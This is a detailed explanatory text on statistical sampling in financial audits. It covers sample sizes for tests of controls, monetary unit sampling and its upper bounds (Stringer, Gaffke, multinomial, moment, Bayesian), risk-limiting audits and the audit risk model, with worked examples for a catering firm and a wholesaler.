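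The formula has no term for population size. It assumes that every draw has the same chance of finding an unsigned order, which is almost true when the sample is a small part of the population. If 120 of the 2,400 orders are unsigned, the chance of finding one on the first draw is 120 in 2,400, or 5 per cent. After 58 signed orders have been drawn, the chance is 120 in 2,342, or 5.1 per cent. Allowing for this increase reduces the required sample from 59 to 58. For a population of 100 million orders, the required sample would be 59.

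In a very small population, each item inspected noticeably reduces the number left. If the firm had only 100 orders and five were unsigned, a sample of 45 would be enough for 95 per cent confidence. Some controls operate only twelve times a year, such as a monthly comparison of the cash book with the bank statement. If the clerk skipped one month, the auditor would have to inspect 11 of the 12 to have a 90 per cent chance of finding it.

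### What one deviation does

Suppose that 58 of the 59 orders are signed and one is not. The deviation rate in the sample is 1.7 per cent, well below the tolerable 5 per cent, but the auditor still can't accept the control at 95 per cent confidence. The upper bound is the rate at which a sample this good would turn up only 5 per cent of the time. The auditor finds it by adding the chance of no deviations to the chance of exactly one, and solving

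(1 − p)^59 + 59p(1 − p)^58 = 0.05.

The solution is about 7.8 per cent. A single unsigned order has raised the upper bound from 5 per cent to nearly 8.

In a PCAOB example, an auditor tests 60 items with a tolerable deviation rate of 5 per cent. An auditor who finds no deviations may accept the control, and one who finds two or more may conclude that the risk is too high. The example leaves out the case of exactly one deviation, which auditors can look up in printed tables. McGraw Hill's *Exhibit EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, taken from the AICPA's sampling guide, gives upper bounds on the deviation rate for 60 items of 4.9 per cent with no deviations, 7.7 per cent with one and 10.2 per cent with two. One deviation is therefore too many at 95 per cent confidence, and also at 90 per cent, where the bound is 6.4 per cent. To accept the control after one deviation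 in 60, the auditor would have to tolerate a 19 per cent risk of being wrong.

A failed test doesn't prove that the control is bad. If the manager leaves only 1 per cent of orders unsigned, which most auditors would find acceptable, a random sample of 59 will contain at least one unsigned order 45 per cent of the time. An auditor who expects a few lapses can plan for one deviation by testing 93 orders instead of 59. The risk of accepting a 5 per cent deviation rate stays at 5 per cent, and the chance of rejecting a control with a 1 per cent deviation rate falls to 24 per cent. Firms that plan for no deviations inspect 34 fewer orders when they find none, but they will often reject controls that worked well enough.

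Rejecting a good control mostly wastes time, because the auditor then does more tests of details than necessary. Accepting a bad control is more serious, because the auditor may do too few. Auditors therefore usually base the sample size on the risk of accepting a bad control and tolerate the risk of rejecting a good one.

### Doubling the sample

Christensen and colleagues write that an auditor who finds a deviation can test more items, look for another control that would catch the same errors, or conclude that the control failed and expand the tests of details. Two of the six firms allowed a team to double the sample and accept the control if the additional items had no deviations. Another firm typically did not expand its samples, because it expected to find more deviations.

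That expectation is reasonable for a bad control. If the true deviation rate is 10 per cent, a second sample of 22 will contain at least one deviation about nine times in ten. If the true rate is 1 per cent, the second sample will contain no deviations about four times in five, so doubling the sample may save the auditor a lot of unnecessary work.

But doubling the sample after finding one deviation also makes auditors more likely to accept a bad control. If the true deviation rate is 10 per cent, the first 22 items contain no deviations 9.8 per cent of the time and exactly one 24.1 per cent of the time (22 × 0.1 × 0.9^21). In 9.8 per cent of the cases with one deviation, the next 22 items contain none. This adds 2.4 percentage points, so the risk of wrongly accepting the control rises from 9.8 to 12.2 per cent.

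An auditor who tests 22 items and doubles the sample only after finding a deviation could easily be misled by looking up the combined result. In McGraw Hill's table for 90 per cent confidence, one deviation in 45 items gives an upper bound of 8.4 per cent, below 10 per cent. But the table assumes that the auditor was going to inspect all 45 items whatever the early ones showed. This auditor would have stopped at 22 if those had contained no deviations, and would have missed any among the other 23.

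The increase from 9.8 to 12.2 per cent is modest, and an auditor who plans ahead can avoid it with slightly larger samples. With two possible stages of 24 items instead of 22, the total risk is 9.7 per cent. For a tolerable rate of 5 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, two stages of 61 items are enough. Bowles's sequential table similarly required more clean items at the first stage than a single test would.

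Extending the sample repeatedly would be much worse. An auditor who kept going until 22 items in a row were clean would eventually accept any control that worked at least some of the time. If 10 per cent of the orders were unsigned, this would take about 92 items on average. To guard against this in federal audits, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tells auditors in its *Financial Audit Manual* (2001) to consult a statistician before expanding a sample or continuing a test that has already produced too many deviations.

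Auditors can also use Bayesian statistics to decide when to stop testing. The auditor starts with a probability for each possible deviation rate and updates these probabilities after every item. IRMI (2008), an article for risk managers, shows how to do this with a standard spreadsheet function. If all rates seem equally likely at first, then after three errors in 100 items the probability that the true rate is below 5 per cent is just under 75 per cent. By the same method, one unsigned order in 59 gives a probability of about 81 per cent, and another 33 signed orders would raise it to 95 per cent.

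The article mainly argues that auditors can stop sampling as soon as they are confident enough, without finishing a sample fixed in advance. In a demonstration for a telecommunications company, its author expected this to cut average sample sizes by over 25 per cent. But the Bayesian probability depends on the auditor's starting beliefs and averages over all the failure rates the auditor thought possible. It does not limit the risk of passing a control that actually fails 10 per cent of the time, and repeated checking gives that control extra chances to pass here too. An auditor who must defend a stated 10 per cent risk would do better with a two-stage plan.

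Whichever plan auditors use, they also need to find out why the manager failed to sign. If the manager was ill that week and nobody took over, every order from that week may be unsigned, and the auditors can check them all. If a clerk sent goods out early to help a friend, that one order may matter more than ten that the manager forgot to sign. GAO's *FAM Volume 1* (2025), the manual's current edition, warns auditors not to assume that an error or fraud is isolated. If they find a misstatement in another test, they should also reconsider their evidence that the controls worked.

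### What a clean sample leaves possible

A clean sample of 59 lets the auditor say, with 95 per cent confidence, that no more than 5 per cent of the orders are unsigned. At the catering firm, that could still be 120 orders. The average order is worth £500, so the unsigned ones could total £60,000, as much as the year's profit. Most of those sales may be genuine, but the sample of signatures can't show this. To put an upper limit on the error in pounds, the auditor needs a test of the amounts, such as monetary unit sampling.

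Rare frauds are even harder to find by random sampling. Suppose a larger company has 100,000 invoices, of which 20 are false. A random sample of 100 will include a false invoice only about 2 per cent of the time. Otherwise the auditor will see nothing wrong, even if he would recognise a false invoice on sight.

The auditor would need to examine about 13,900 invoices to have a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one of the 20. (The simple formula gives nearly 15,000 because it doesn't account for the sample being a substantial part of the population.) At ten minutes an invoice, this would take more than 2,300 hours. Even then, the auditor might draw a false invoice and pass it if whoever invented the sale had also forged the manager's signature.

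## Sampling to put a limit on the error in a balance

A test of signatures gives the auditor a rate of error, but judging a balance requires an amount. Suppose a wholesaler's ledger shows that its customers owe $10 million. The auditor sets the tolerable misstatement, the largest total error the auditor can accept in the balance, at $300,000. After examining a sample of accounts, the auditor wants to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the balance is overstated by no more than this amount.

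Using the standard method from survey statistics, an auditor would draw 100 accounts at random, find the error in each, and multiply the average error by the number of accounts in the ledger. The spread of the errors would determine the standard error, and adding and subtracting about two standard errors would give a 95 per cent interval. This works well for household incomes, because almost every household has some income and a sample shows how much incomes vary, but it works less well for a ledger, where most accounts contain no error.

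### How often recorded amounts are wrong

Johnson, Leitch and Neter (1981) studied the errors in 55 audits of receivables, the money that customers owe, and 26 audits of inventory. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a late-1980s report for the US National Research Council, summarises their results. The median error rate was 2.4 per cent of accounts for receivables and 15.4 per cent of items for inventory. Rates varied widely among the receivables audits, from 0.4 per cent or less in a quarter of them to 8.9 per cent or more in another quarter.

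Ordinary audits probably involve fewer errors than this. All the data came from one large accounting firm, and the researchers picked data sets with enough errors to show how they were distributed. Even at the median error rate for receivables in these data sets, a random sample of 100 accounts will contain only two or three errors on average.

Most of the errors in receivables were overstatements, while inventory errors were split about equally between overstatements and understatements. Many sets of receivables had a cluster of accounts overstated by 100 per cent. This can happen when a customer has paid in full and nobody has recorded the payment.

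### Why the survey formulas fail

If 1 per cent of the accounts are wrong, about 37 per cent of random samples of 100 will contain no errors (0.99^100). The average error and the spread in such a sample are both zero, so the formula gives a total error of zero with no margin on either side.

Finding one small error hardly helps. If the error is $500, the sample average is $5 an account and the formula gives an upper limit of about $15. The true average could easily be $20 if the sample missed the larger errors and so understated how much errors vary.

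Frost and Tamura (1987) calculated how often this goes wrong. They assumed that all errors were overstatements and drew the amounts from an exponential distribution, in which small errors are common and large ones rare. The true error should exceed the upper limit of a 95 per cent interval 2.5 per cent of the time. In samples of 100 items with a 1 per cent error rate, it exceeded the limit 48.5 per cent of the time. Samples with no errors account for about three-quarters of these failures.

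Larger samples reduce the failure rate only slowly. With 800 items and the same error rate, the true error still exceeded the limit 14.4 per cent of the time. The failure rate depends on how many errors the auditor can expect to find. Frost and Tamura's results include five combinations of sample size and error rate that average eight errors per sample, from 50 items at 16 per cent to 800 items at 1 per cent. The failure rate in all five was between 14.0 and 14.5 per cent. Even with 128 errors expected, it was 4.5 per cent.

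The true error almost never fell below the lower limit. This limit matters to tax authorities, which use sampling to estimate how much of a company's claimed expenses to disallow and do not want to disallow too much. An authority that relied on the formula would usually disallow less than its evidence justified.

Neter and Loebbecke (1975) had found the same weakness with real ledgers. They took four accounting populations from actual audits, created versions with different error rates, and drew 600 samples of 100 items from each. An interval based on average errors should have contained the true amount 95.4 per cent of the time. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, it did so only 21 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on the population. In one population, it did so only 75 per cent of the time even when 30 per cent of the items were wrong.

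An auditor can avoid the zero margin by ignoring the recorded amounts and multiplying the average correct amount in the sample by the number of accounts. The correct amounts always vary because accounts differ in size, but this variation also makes the estimate very rough. In Neter and Loebbecke's simulations, its typical error was 18 to 36 per cent of the total. For the wholesaler, that would be $1.8 million to $3.6 million, many times the tolerable misstatement. Dividing the accounts into groups by size makes the estimate much more precise.

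Stringer, whose sampling plan Haskins & Sells adopted in 1962, had another objection to this method. He argued in 1963 that every sample without errors should lead to the same conclusion. Two auditors who each draw 100 accounts and find no errors have learned the same thing about the ledger, but this method would give them different estimates if one happened to draw larger accounts.

### Selecting dollars instead of accounts

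Working with Frederick Stephan, a statistician at Princeton, Stringer developed a method that met this requirement. According to Tucker, his research included an evaluation of earlier sampling plans and a behavioural laboratory experiment. Stringer presented the plan to the American Statistical Association in 1963 but gave few details. Van Heerden had published a similar solution in 1961, but American accountants were slow to hear of it.

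The method is now called monetary unit sampling. For the wholesaler, the auditor treats the balance as 10 million separate dollars and selects 100 of them.

1. Divide the balance by the number of selections to get the interval: $10 million / 100 = $100,000.
2. Take out every account of $100,000 or more and examine it in full. (Suppose the wholesaler has none.)
3. Pick a random starting point between 1 and 100,000, say 37,000.
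4. Go through the ledger keeping a running total of the balances. Select the accounts containing the 37,000th dollar, the 137,000th, the 237,000th and so on.
5. Examine the whole of each selected account, since nobody can audit a single dollar of it.

The start of the ledger might look like this.

| Account | Balance | Running total | Selected dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $22,000 | $22,000 | none |
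| B | $31,000 | $53,000 | 37,000th |
| C | $9,000 | $62,000 | none |
| D | $64,000 | $126,000 | none |
| E | $18,000 | $144,000 | 137,000th |
| F | $60,000 | $204,000 | none |
| G | $40,000 | $244,000 | 237,000th |

The sample missed account D and included the much smaller account E, even though D had a 64 per cent chance of selection before the random start and E only 18 per cent. An account's chance of selection is its balance divided by the interval, so the auditor spends more effort on accounts that could contain large overstatements. Larger accounts also tend to be wrong more often. In the audits that Johnson, Leitch and Neter studied, the median error rate for receivables was 4.0 per cent when counted by dollars and 2.4 per cent when counted by accounts.

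For each selected account, the auditor works out the taint, which is the error divided by the recorded amount. If account G is recorded at $40,000 but should be $20,000, its taint is 0.5, as though each recorded dollar were overstated by 50 cents. If account E is correct, its taint is zero.

To project the errors onto the whole balance, the auditor adds up the taints and multiplies the total by the interval. An account with balance y and error d has a y/100,000 chance of selection, and if selected it adds 100,000 × d/y to the projection. Multiplying the two gives d, so on average each account contributes its own error.

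The taint also solves the problem that the survey formulas could not. If an account can be overstated by no more than its recorded amount, every taint lies between 0 and 1. In the worst case, each wrong dollar is wholly false, and the total error equals the total recorded amount of the wrong accounts. An auditor who can put a limit on the proportion of wrong dollars, as in a test of controls, can therefore also put a limit on the error in dollars, even if the sample contains no errors.

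Sampling at fixed intervals carries the usual risk that errors follow a repeating pattern. In *A Comparison of Lahiri and Sieve Sampling with Traditional MUS Methods*, Horgan (1998) compared five ways of selecting units of money. She drew 1,000 samples for each method and sample size from populations based on two real debtor ledgers.

Cell selection draws a separate random unit within each interval, which avoids the pattern problem but can select the same large account twice. In sieve selection, the auditor draws a random number up to the interval for each account and examines the account if its balance is at least that number. This method needs no running total, but the sample size varies. With a target of 100, the sample ranged from 74 to 125 accounts in one ledger.

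Drawing 100 units at random from the other ledger, which had 586 accounts, selected only 70 to 90 different accounts, because large accounts were drawn more than once. In ledgers with large accounts, systematic, cell and sieve selection gave more precise results than purely random selection. The choice of method did not affect how often the calculated limits held.

Horgan also cites a 1988 study in which all twelve national accounting firms in the United States used monetary unit sampling to some degree. Some firms may still have evaluated the errors by judgement, which would help explain the reports that nonstatistical sampling prevailed soon afterwards.

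### Calculating the upper bound

Suppose for now that every wrong dollar is wholly false. If a sample of this size would contain λ false dollars on average, the number it actually contains follows, to a close approximation, the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. The chance of finding m or fewer is

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + … + λ^m/m!).

For 95 per cent confidence, the auditor finds the λ that makes this chance 5 per cent. If the sample has no errors, e^(−λ) = 0.05 and λ is 2.996. If it has one, e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.05 and λ is 4.744.

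| Errors found | Poisson factor at 95% confidence | Increase from the previous factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.996 | |
| 1 | 4.744 | 1.748 |
| 2 | 6.296 | 1.552 |

Multiplying the factor by the interval gives an upper bound on the error. With no errors among the 100 selections, the bound is 2.996 × $100,000, or about $299,600. This is just below the tolerable misstatement of $300,000, so the auditor can accept the balance.

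When the auditor does find errors, using the full factors would treat an account overstated by a fifth as wholly false. Stringer's formula counts each increase only in proportion to a taint. The auditor ranks the taints from largest to smallest, t₁, t₂ and so on, and calculates

upper bound = interval × [λ₀ + (λ₁ − λ₀)t₁ + (λ₂ − λ₁)t₂ + …],

where λ₀, λ₁ and λ₂ are the Poisson factors for zero, one and two errors. Ranking the taints in this order is cautious, because it multiplies the largest taint by the largest increase.

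Suppose the auditor finds two overstated accounts. Account G should be $20,000 instead of $40,000, a taint of 0.5. Another account should be $12,000 instead of $15,000, a taint of 0.2. The two errors total $23,000, and the projected error is (0.5 + 0.2) × $100,000 = $70,000. The Stringer bound has three parts.

| Part of the bound | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance with no errors | 2.996 × $100,000 | $299,600 |
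| First taint | 1.748 × 0.5 × $100,000 | $87,400 |
| Second taint | 1.552 × 0.2 × $100,000 | $31,000 |
| **Upper bound** | | **$418,000** |

The auditor cannot accept the balance on this evidence. The best estimate of the error is still only $70,000, but the sample is too small to rule out an error above the tolerable amount of $300,000.

This sample had almost no room for errors, because the bound with no errors is only about $427 below the limit. If an account recorded at $40,000 were overstated by just $100, its taint of 0.0025 would add $437 to the bound and the balance would fail. An auditor who expects even trivial errors needs more than 100 selections.

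### Understatements and unrecorded items

Monetary unit sampling is a poor way to look for understatements, because an understated account is less likely to be selected than it should be. Suppose a customer who owes $90,000 appears in the ledger as owing $1,000, and the auditor has a 1 per cent chance of selecting the account. If the auditor selects it, the taint is −89 and the projected understatement is $8.9 million. Otherwise, the auditor misses the error entirely. The projections average out to the true error of $89,000, but neither result is useful.

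An unrecorded sale has no dollars in the ledger, so the method can never select it. Auditors also have to examine accounts with zero or negative balances separately.

The method therefore suits receivables, where overstatement is the main danger, much better than it suits payables. Ham, Losell and Smieliauskas (1985) found that errors in accounts payable and purchases tended to be understatements. For those accounts, an auditor could instead look at payments made after the year end and check whether the company recorded the debts in time.

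### Why the bound is often too high

In allowing for undetected errors, Stringer's formula treats each affected dollar as wholly false. Suppose that 2 per cent of the wholesaler's dollars are in accounts overstated by a tenth. The total error is $20,000, a fifteenth of the tolerable $300,000. But 87 per cent of samples will contain at least one of those accounts, and a single taint of 0.1 raises the bound to about $317,000. The auditor would therefore usually fail to accept the balance, even though its error is well below the tolerable amount.

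The bound remains too high when errors are widespread and small. If 30 per cent of the dollars were overstated by a tenth, the true error would be $300,000. A sample with 30 such errors would give a bound of about $677,000, more than twice the true error.

Rejecting a sound balance can be expensive, because the auditor may have to test more accounts or may ask the company to change figures that were nearly correct. For this reason, researchers have spent decades looking for tighter bounds.

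Stringer's worst case is plausible, however. When Horgan examined samples from her two ledgers, 44 per cent of the misstatements in one and 75 per cent in the other were overstatements of 100 per cent. A balance recorded for an invented customer would also be overstated by 100 per cent. If 3 per cent of the wholesaler's dollars, or $300,000, were wholly false, a sample of 100 would contain none of them 4.8 per cent of the time. With a much lower allowance for a clean sample, the auditor would have less than 95 per cent confidence against this kind of error.

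### What has been proved about its coverage

A bound's coverage is the proportion of samples in which it is at least as high as the true error. A 95 per cent bound should have coverage of at least 95 per cent, whatever errors the ledger contains. When every taint is 0 or 1, Stringer's formula reduces to an ordinary bound on a proportion, which is known to have sufficient coverage. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* reported that nobody knew whether coverage was always sufficient for taints between 0 and 1, and that it had found no explanation of the formula, even an intuitive one, in the auditing literature.

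Simulations provided strong evidence that the coverage was at least as high as stated. But a simulation only tests the populations that researchers think to create, and an auditor doesn't know whether the client's ledger resembles any of them.

Pap and van Zuijlen later showed that Stringer's bound can fail at confidence levels below 50 per cent. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021) reports this result and says that the bound's coverage at higher levels was still unknown. Auditors working at 90 or 95 per cent therefore had neither a proof that the bound holds nor a counterexample, and no proof seems to have appeared since.

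Mathematicians have made more progress with a rival bound that Norbert Gaffke proposed in 2005. In *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*, Vlassis and Thomas (2026) proved his conjecture that the underlying test is valid for any independent nonnegative amounts. Because taints lie between 0 and 1, the result gives a valid upper bound on the average taint.

To calculate it for the wholesaler, the auditor takes the 100 taints, 98 of which are zero, and adds an imaginary taint of 1 to represent the worst case. The auditor then gives these 101 values random weights that add up to one, with every set of weights equally likely, and works out the weighted average. The upper bound is the value that 95 per cent of such averages fall below.

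With taints of 0.5 and 0.2, this comes to about 3.83 per cent of the balance, or $383,000. The Stringer bound was $418,000, or about $410,000 if the auditor uses the exact binomial distribution instead of the Poisson approximation. Gaffke's bound is tighter here, but also well above $300,000. If the sample has no errors, it equals the binomial version of Stringer's bound, about $295,000.

*Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) found that Gaffke's interval was the shortest of those it compared in simulations. It also showed that the underlying test can be improved in some cases, but this has not yet produced a tighter interval that is generally useful. *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (Bissias and Learned-Miller, 2026) proved that no valid bound that ranks possible samples in the same order as Gaffke's can improve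 on it. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) comes with free software for Python, R and web browsers, so an auditor would not need to program the calculation.

Vlassis and Thomas's proof assumes independent observations. Taking every 100,000th dollar does not satisfy this, but drawing dollars at random with replacement does. An auditor who wants the proven guarantee would have to draw dollars this way and accept that some large accounts may come up twice.

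### Multinomial, moment and Bayesian bounds

*Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* compared several methods on the same hypothetical samples of 100 dollars. The table gives some of its 95 per cent upper bounds as percentages of the balance. The figures for Gaffke's bound come from applying the procedure above to the same samples.

| Bound | No errors | One taint of 0.25 | Taints of 0.40 and 0.25 |
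|---|---|---|---|
| Stringer | 2.95 | 3.38 | 4.01 |
| Gaffke | 2.95 | 3.23 | 3.72 |
| Multinomial | 2.95 | 2.99 | 3.15 |
| Moment | 2.95 | 1.56 | 2.39 |
| Cox and Snell (Bayesian) | 1.18 | 1.82 | 2.48 |

Fienberg, Neter and Leitch proposed the multinomial bound in 1977. They sorted sampled dollars into 101 categories, from 0 to 100 cents of error. The auditor considers every possible mix of these categories in the ledger and rules out any with less than a 5 per cent chance of producing a sample at least as good as the actual one. The bound is the largest average error among the mixes that remain.

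A sample counts as at least as good as the auditor's if it has no more errors and each error is no larger than the corresponding one in the auditor's sample. The number of cases to work through grows quickly, from 429 with six errors to 4,862 with eight. In 1978 the method's inventors, using a large IBM computer, stopped at seven errors. Researchers later made bigger samples manageable by grouping similar taints and treating every taint in a group as equal to the largest one.

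In a 1985 simulation by Plante, Neter and Leitch, the multinomial bound was tighter than Stringer's, and its coverage was not significantly different from 95 per cent. However, its true coverage remained unproved. In *Towards Automated Confidence Bound Provers and Searchers*, Phan and Learned-Miller (2026) trace the study of bounds based on ranking samples to the 1977 article. They prove that such a bound is valid if a single score ranks all possible samples.

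The rule of Fienberg and his colleagues does not rank every pair of samples. For example, it does not determine whether taints of 0.5 and 0.1 are better or worse than two taints of 0.3. The proof therefore doesn't cover their bound as it stands, although an auditor could choose a score and build a valid bound from it. *On the admissibility of bounds on the mean* (2025) also draws on the 1977 article.

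The moment bound, which Dworin and Grimlund published in 1984, approximates the distribution of the average taint with a gamma curve. Horgan notes that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen adopted it to replace Stringer's. In simulations, its coverage has been close to the stated level. But in the table, finding an overstatement of 25 per cent lowers the bound from 2.95 to 1.56 per cent, or from $295,000 to $156,000 on the wholesaler's balance.

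This happens because the method adds an imaginary taint to the sample. Its inventors set that taint high for a sample with no errors so that the result would match Stringer's, but the taint drops as soon as the auditor finds a small error. An auditor might struggle to explain in court why finding an overstatement made him more confident in the balance.

Bayesian methods can limit the amount of error as well as its rate. Cox and Snell (1979) described the auditor's starting beliefs with one distribution for the error rate and another for the average taint, and updated both with the sample. In the example above, the auditor expects 10 per cent of the dollars to be in error, with an average taint of 0.4. After a clean sample, the bound is 1.18 per cent, or $118,000 for the wholesaler. It is lower partly because the auditor no longer treats every undetected error as total.

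Past audits of the same company can give an auditor good grounds for such beliefs. But Neter and Godfrey (1985) found that the starting values strongly affect the coverage of Cox and Snell's bound, even with samples of 500. They also identified cautious starting values that worked well in the populations they tested. A new fraud could still make a company's past error rates a poor guide, and an auditor under pressure to finish could pick the beliefs that let the balance pass.

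Researchers have also tried methods that rely more directly on the data. One is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed taints. *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing* points out that it may perform poorly when most of the taints are zero, and proposes empirical likelihood instead, which tends to give high upper bounds when the data are skewed.

Gaffke's bound is easier to defend than the others, because it is tighter than Stringer's in these examples and has a proof. Stringer's is still reasonable for firms that already use it, since its known fault is being too cautious. The savings from the other three depend on assumptions or simulations, and a handful of errors is too few for the auditor to check whether these fit the client's ledger.

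### Examining transactions until the limit is low enough

All these bounds assume that the auditor fixes the sample size in advance. Stopping as soon as the result looks good raises the risk of accepting a bad balance, as it does in a test of controls. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) developed intervals that hold at every sample size at once, so the auditor can update the interval as the work proceeds and stop when it is narrow enough.

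The method can be understood as a series of bets. Take one possible value for the misstated share of the balance, say 4 per cent. A gambler bets against that value as each transaction comes in, at odds that would be fair if it were correct. If it is correct, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning one dollar into 20. If the dollar does grow to 20, the auditor can rule out 4 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, however many times he has checked the results. The values not yet ruled out form the interval.

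Election auditors face a similar problem when they check ballots by hand against a reported count. Most batches of ballots contain little or no error, but a few may contain large errors. As *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) explains, election auditors have borrowed from financial auditing the method of selecting batches in proportion to their possible error, and their trinomial bound is closely related to the multinomial bound.

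Shekhar and colleagues also let the auditor use outside information, such as software's prediction of which transactions are wrong. If the predictions are good, the auditor can use them to guide the selection and correct for the unequal chances of selection when calculating the interval. If they are poor, the auditor may have to examine more transactions to reach the same precision, but the guarantee still holds. The guarantee does require the auditor to find the correct amount for each selected transaction, since an overlooked error enters the calculation as a taint of zero.

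## Deciding how much assurance a sample must give, and acting on errors

The wholesaler's auditor needed 100 selections because he wanted 95 per cent confidence from the sample alone. An auditor usually has other evidence about the same balance, such as a test of controls, and can then accept less confidence from the sample. The audit risk model gives a way of working out how much less:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

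Audit risk is the chance that a balance contains a misstatement above the tolerable amount and the auditor misses it. Inherent risk is the chance that such a misstatement would arise if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls would fail to prevent or catch it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own tests would miss it. The auditor can assess inherent and control risk but not change them, and can lower detection risk by testing more.

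Suppose the auditor wants an audit risk of 5 per cent. He sets inherent risk at 100 per cent, the worst case. He thinks the wholesaler's controls would catch a $300,000 misstatement about half the time, so he sets control risk at 50 per cent. Detection risk can then be as high as 0.05 / 0.5, or 10 per cent. The sample therefore has to give 90 per cent confidence instead of 95, and 77 selections are enough for that.

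The PCAOB splits detection risk into two parts, one for tests of details and one for the auditor's other tests. The other tests are mostly analytical procedures, in which the auditor compares a recorded figure with the figure he expects. For example, he might multiply the wholesaler's average daily sales by the number of days its customers usually take to pay. The table combines some of the PCAOB's figures with the selections the wholesaler's auditor would need if he expected no errors.

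| Control risk | Risk that the other tests miss the error | Risk allowed for the sample | Selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5% | 100 |
| 50% | 100% | 10% | 77 |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 54 |
| 50% | 30% | 33% | 37 |
| 10% | 100% | 50% | 24 |

Because the risks multiply, each piece of other evidence reduces the number of error-free selections the auditor needs by a fixed amount. If the auditor would otherwise need 100, controls that would miss the error half the time reduce that number by 23, and a comparison that would miss it 30 per cent of the time reduces it by another 40, leaving 37. If the other evidence already brings the risk below 5 per cent, the PCAOB accepts that a test of details may be unnecessary.

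### Confidence levels at six large firms

Christensen and colleagues found that six large firms used confidence levels from 30 to 96 per cent for tests of details. One firm thought 30 per cent appropriate when inherent and control risk were low and analytical procedures were effective. It used 95 per cent when there were significant risks, control risk was high and analytical procedures were ineffective. For the wholesaler's balance, an auditor would need to select 100 items for 95 per cent confidence and 12 for 30 per cent.

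Twelve selections are weak evidence on their own. If $300,000 of the balance were false, there would be a 69 per cent chance that none of the twelve included a false dollar. Even if $1 million were false, the chance would be 28 per cent. At a 5 per cent audit risk, an auditor can justify a sample this small only if there is at most a 7 per cent chance that a material misstatement occurred and escaped every other check.

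The firms also differed in how much error they planned for. Two often planned for none, while another allowed for errors of 20 per cent of tolerable misstatement. At 95 per cent confidence, the wholesaler's auditor would need 159 selections to allow for one wholly false dollar. That error would project to about $63,000, roughly a fifth of the tolerable amount. Most of the firms' samples had 10 to 100 items.

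An auditor short of time can therefore save a lot of work by assessing the risks as low. Elder and others report in a research review that, to reduce testing, auditors may underestimate risks and the assurance they need, though some of the studies predate current standards on assessing risk.

### Multiplying judgements as if they were measurements

The model's arithmetic is more exact than the judgements that go into it. Auditors cannot measure control risk, so they have to estimate it. An auditor who put it at 30 per cent instead of 50 would need 60 selections instead of 77, and might never learn which estimate was closer to the truth.

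Multiplying the risks can also give a wrong result. The PCAOB describes the risks as independent, but its definitions make each one depend on the earlier safeguards having failed. The auditor can therefore multiply them only if he estimates how often his comparison would miss an error *that had already got past the controls*. He is more likely to judge the controls and the comparison separately, by how well each works in general.

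If the wholesaler's sales director invents sales, approves the orders himself and supplies the sales figures for the auditor's comparison, the controls and the comparison fail together. An auditor who relied on both and made 37 selections would miss a $300,000 fraud about a third of the time, although he had planned for a 5 per cent risk of missing it. The PCAOB warns that the model does not include every relevant factor. The model also assumes that nonsampling risk is negligible, which is doubtful if the director can forge a delivery note.

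Even with perfect inputs, audit risk differs from the chance that an approved balance is wrong. If 500 of 1,000 balances are materially misstated and detection risk is 10 per cent, the auditor approves 50 of the misstated ones. If he also approves all 500 sound balances, 50 of the 550 approved balances, or 9 per cent, are wrong. To reduce this to 5 per cent in the wholesaler's case, he would need 99 selections instead of 77.

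A Bayesian calculation answers the question about approved balances directly because it includes a starting probability, and it can also allow for safeguards that fail together. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a one in five chance that any material misstatement would be the director's work, in which case both safeguards would fail. The overall chance that both fail is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 32 per cent, instead of 15 per cent, and the auditor would need 62 selections instead of 37.

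Derks, de Swart and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Bayesian Approach to Audit Evidence* that the usual statistical tests cannot give auditors evidence in favour of a conclusion. In their example, an auditor wants to know whether more than 3 per cent of purchase orders have an incorrect signature, and finds no incorrect signatures in a sample of 99. They describe the usual test as assuming that the rate is 3 per cent or less and looking for evidence against this. The sample provides no such evidence, but the test does not count that as support for the assumption.

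This objection is weaker if the auditor reverses the test, an option Derks and colleagues mention in a footnote. The auditor then starts by assuming that the rate is above 3 per cent. If that were true, a clean sample of 99 would occur less than 5 per cent of the time, so finding one allows the auditor to reject the assumption. All the sample sizes in the table above rest on this reasoning.

Derks and colleagues recommend the Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the sample. If the auditor initially treats every error rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, a sample of 99 orders without errors is about 650 times more probable under a rate of 3 per cent or less than under a higher one. If the auditor rules out rates above 10 per cent beforehand, the factor falls to about 47, because the comparison no longer includes absurd rates such as 60 per cent. The Bayesian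 method still relies on the auditor's judgement, but the auditor records that judgement in the file, where a reviewer can challenge it.

### From an error to a decision

When a sample contains errors, the auditor first projects them onto the population. In a PCAOB example, an auditor examines 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000. Since the sample is a twentieth of the items, the projected overstatement is $60,000.

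The firms in the 2015 survey mostly projected errors using two methods. Difference projection multiplies the average error per sampled item by the number of items in the balance, which gives $60,000 here. Ratio projection divides the total error in the sample by the sample's value and applies that rate to the whole balance. If the 1,000 items totalled $1 million and the 50 sampled items totalled $40,000, the rate would be 7.5 per cent and the projection $75,000. One firm calculated both and used the larger.

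The auditor adds the projection to any errors in items he examined individually. He then has to allow for sampling risk, because the true error may be well above the projection. The PCAOB gives no formula for this allowance, but it does give an example. If tolerable misstatement is $50,000, the PCAOB regards a projection of $10,000 from a suitable sample as reasonably safe, and one close to $50,000 as probably too risky.

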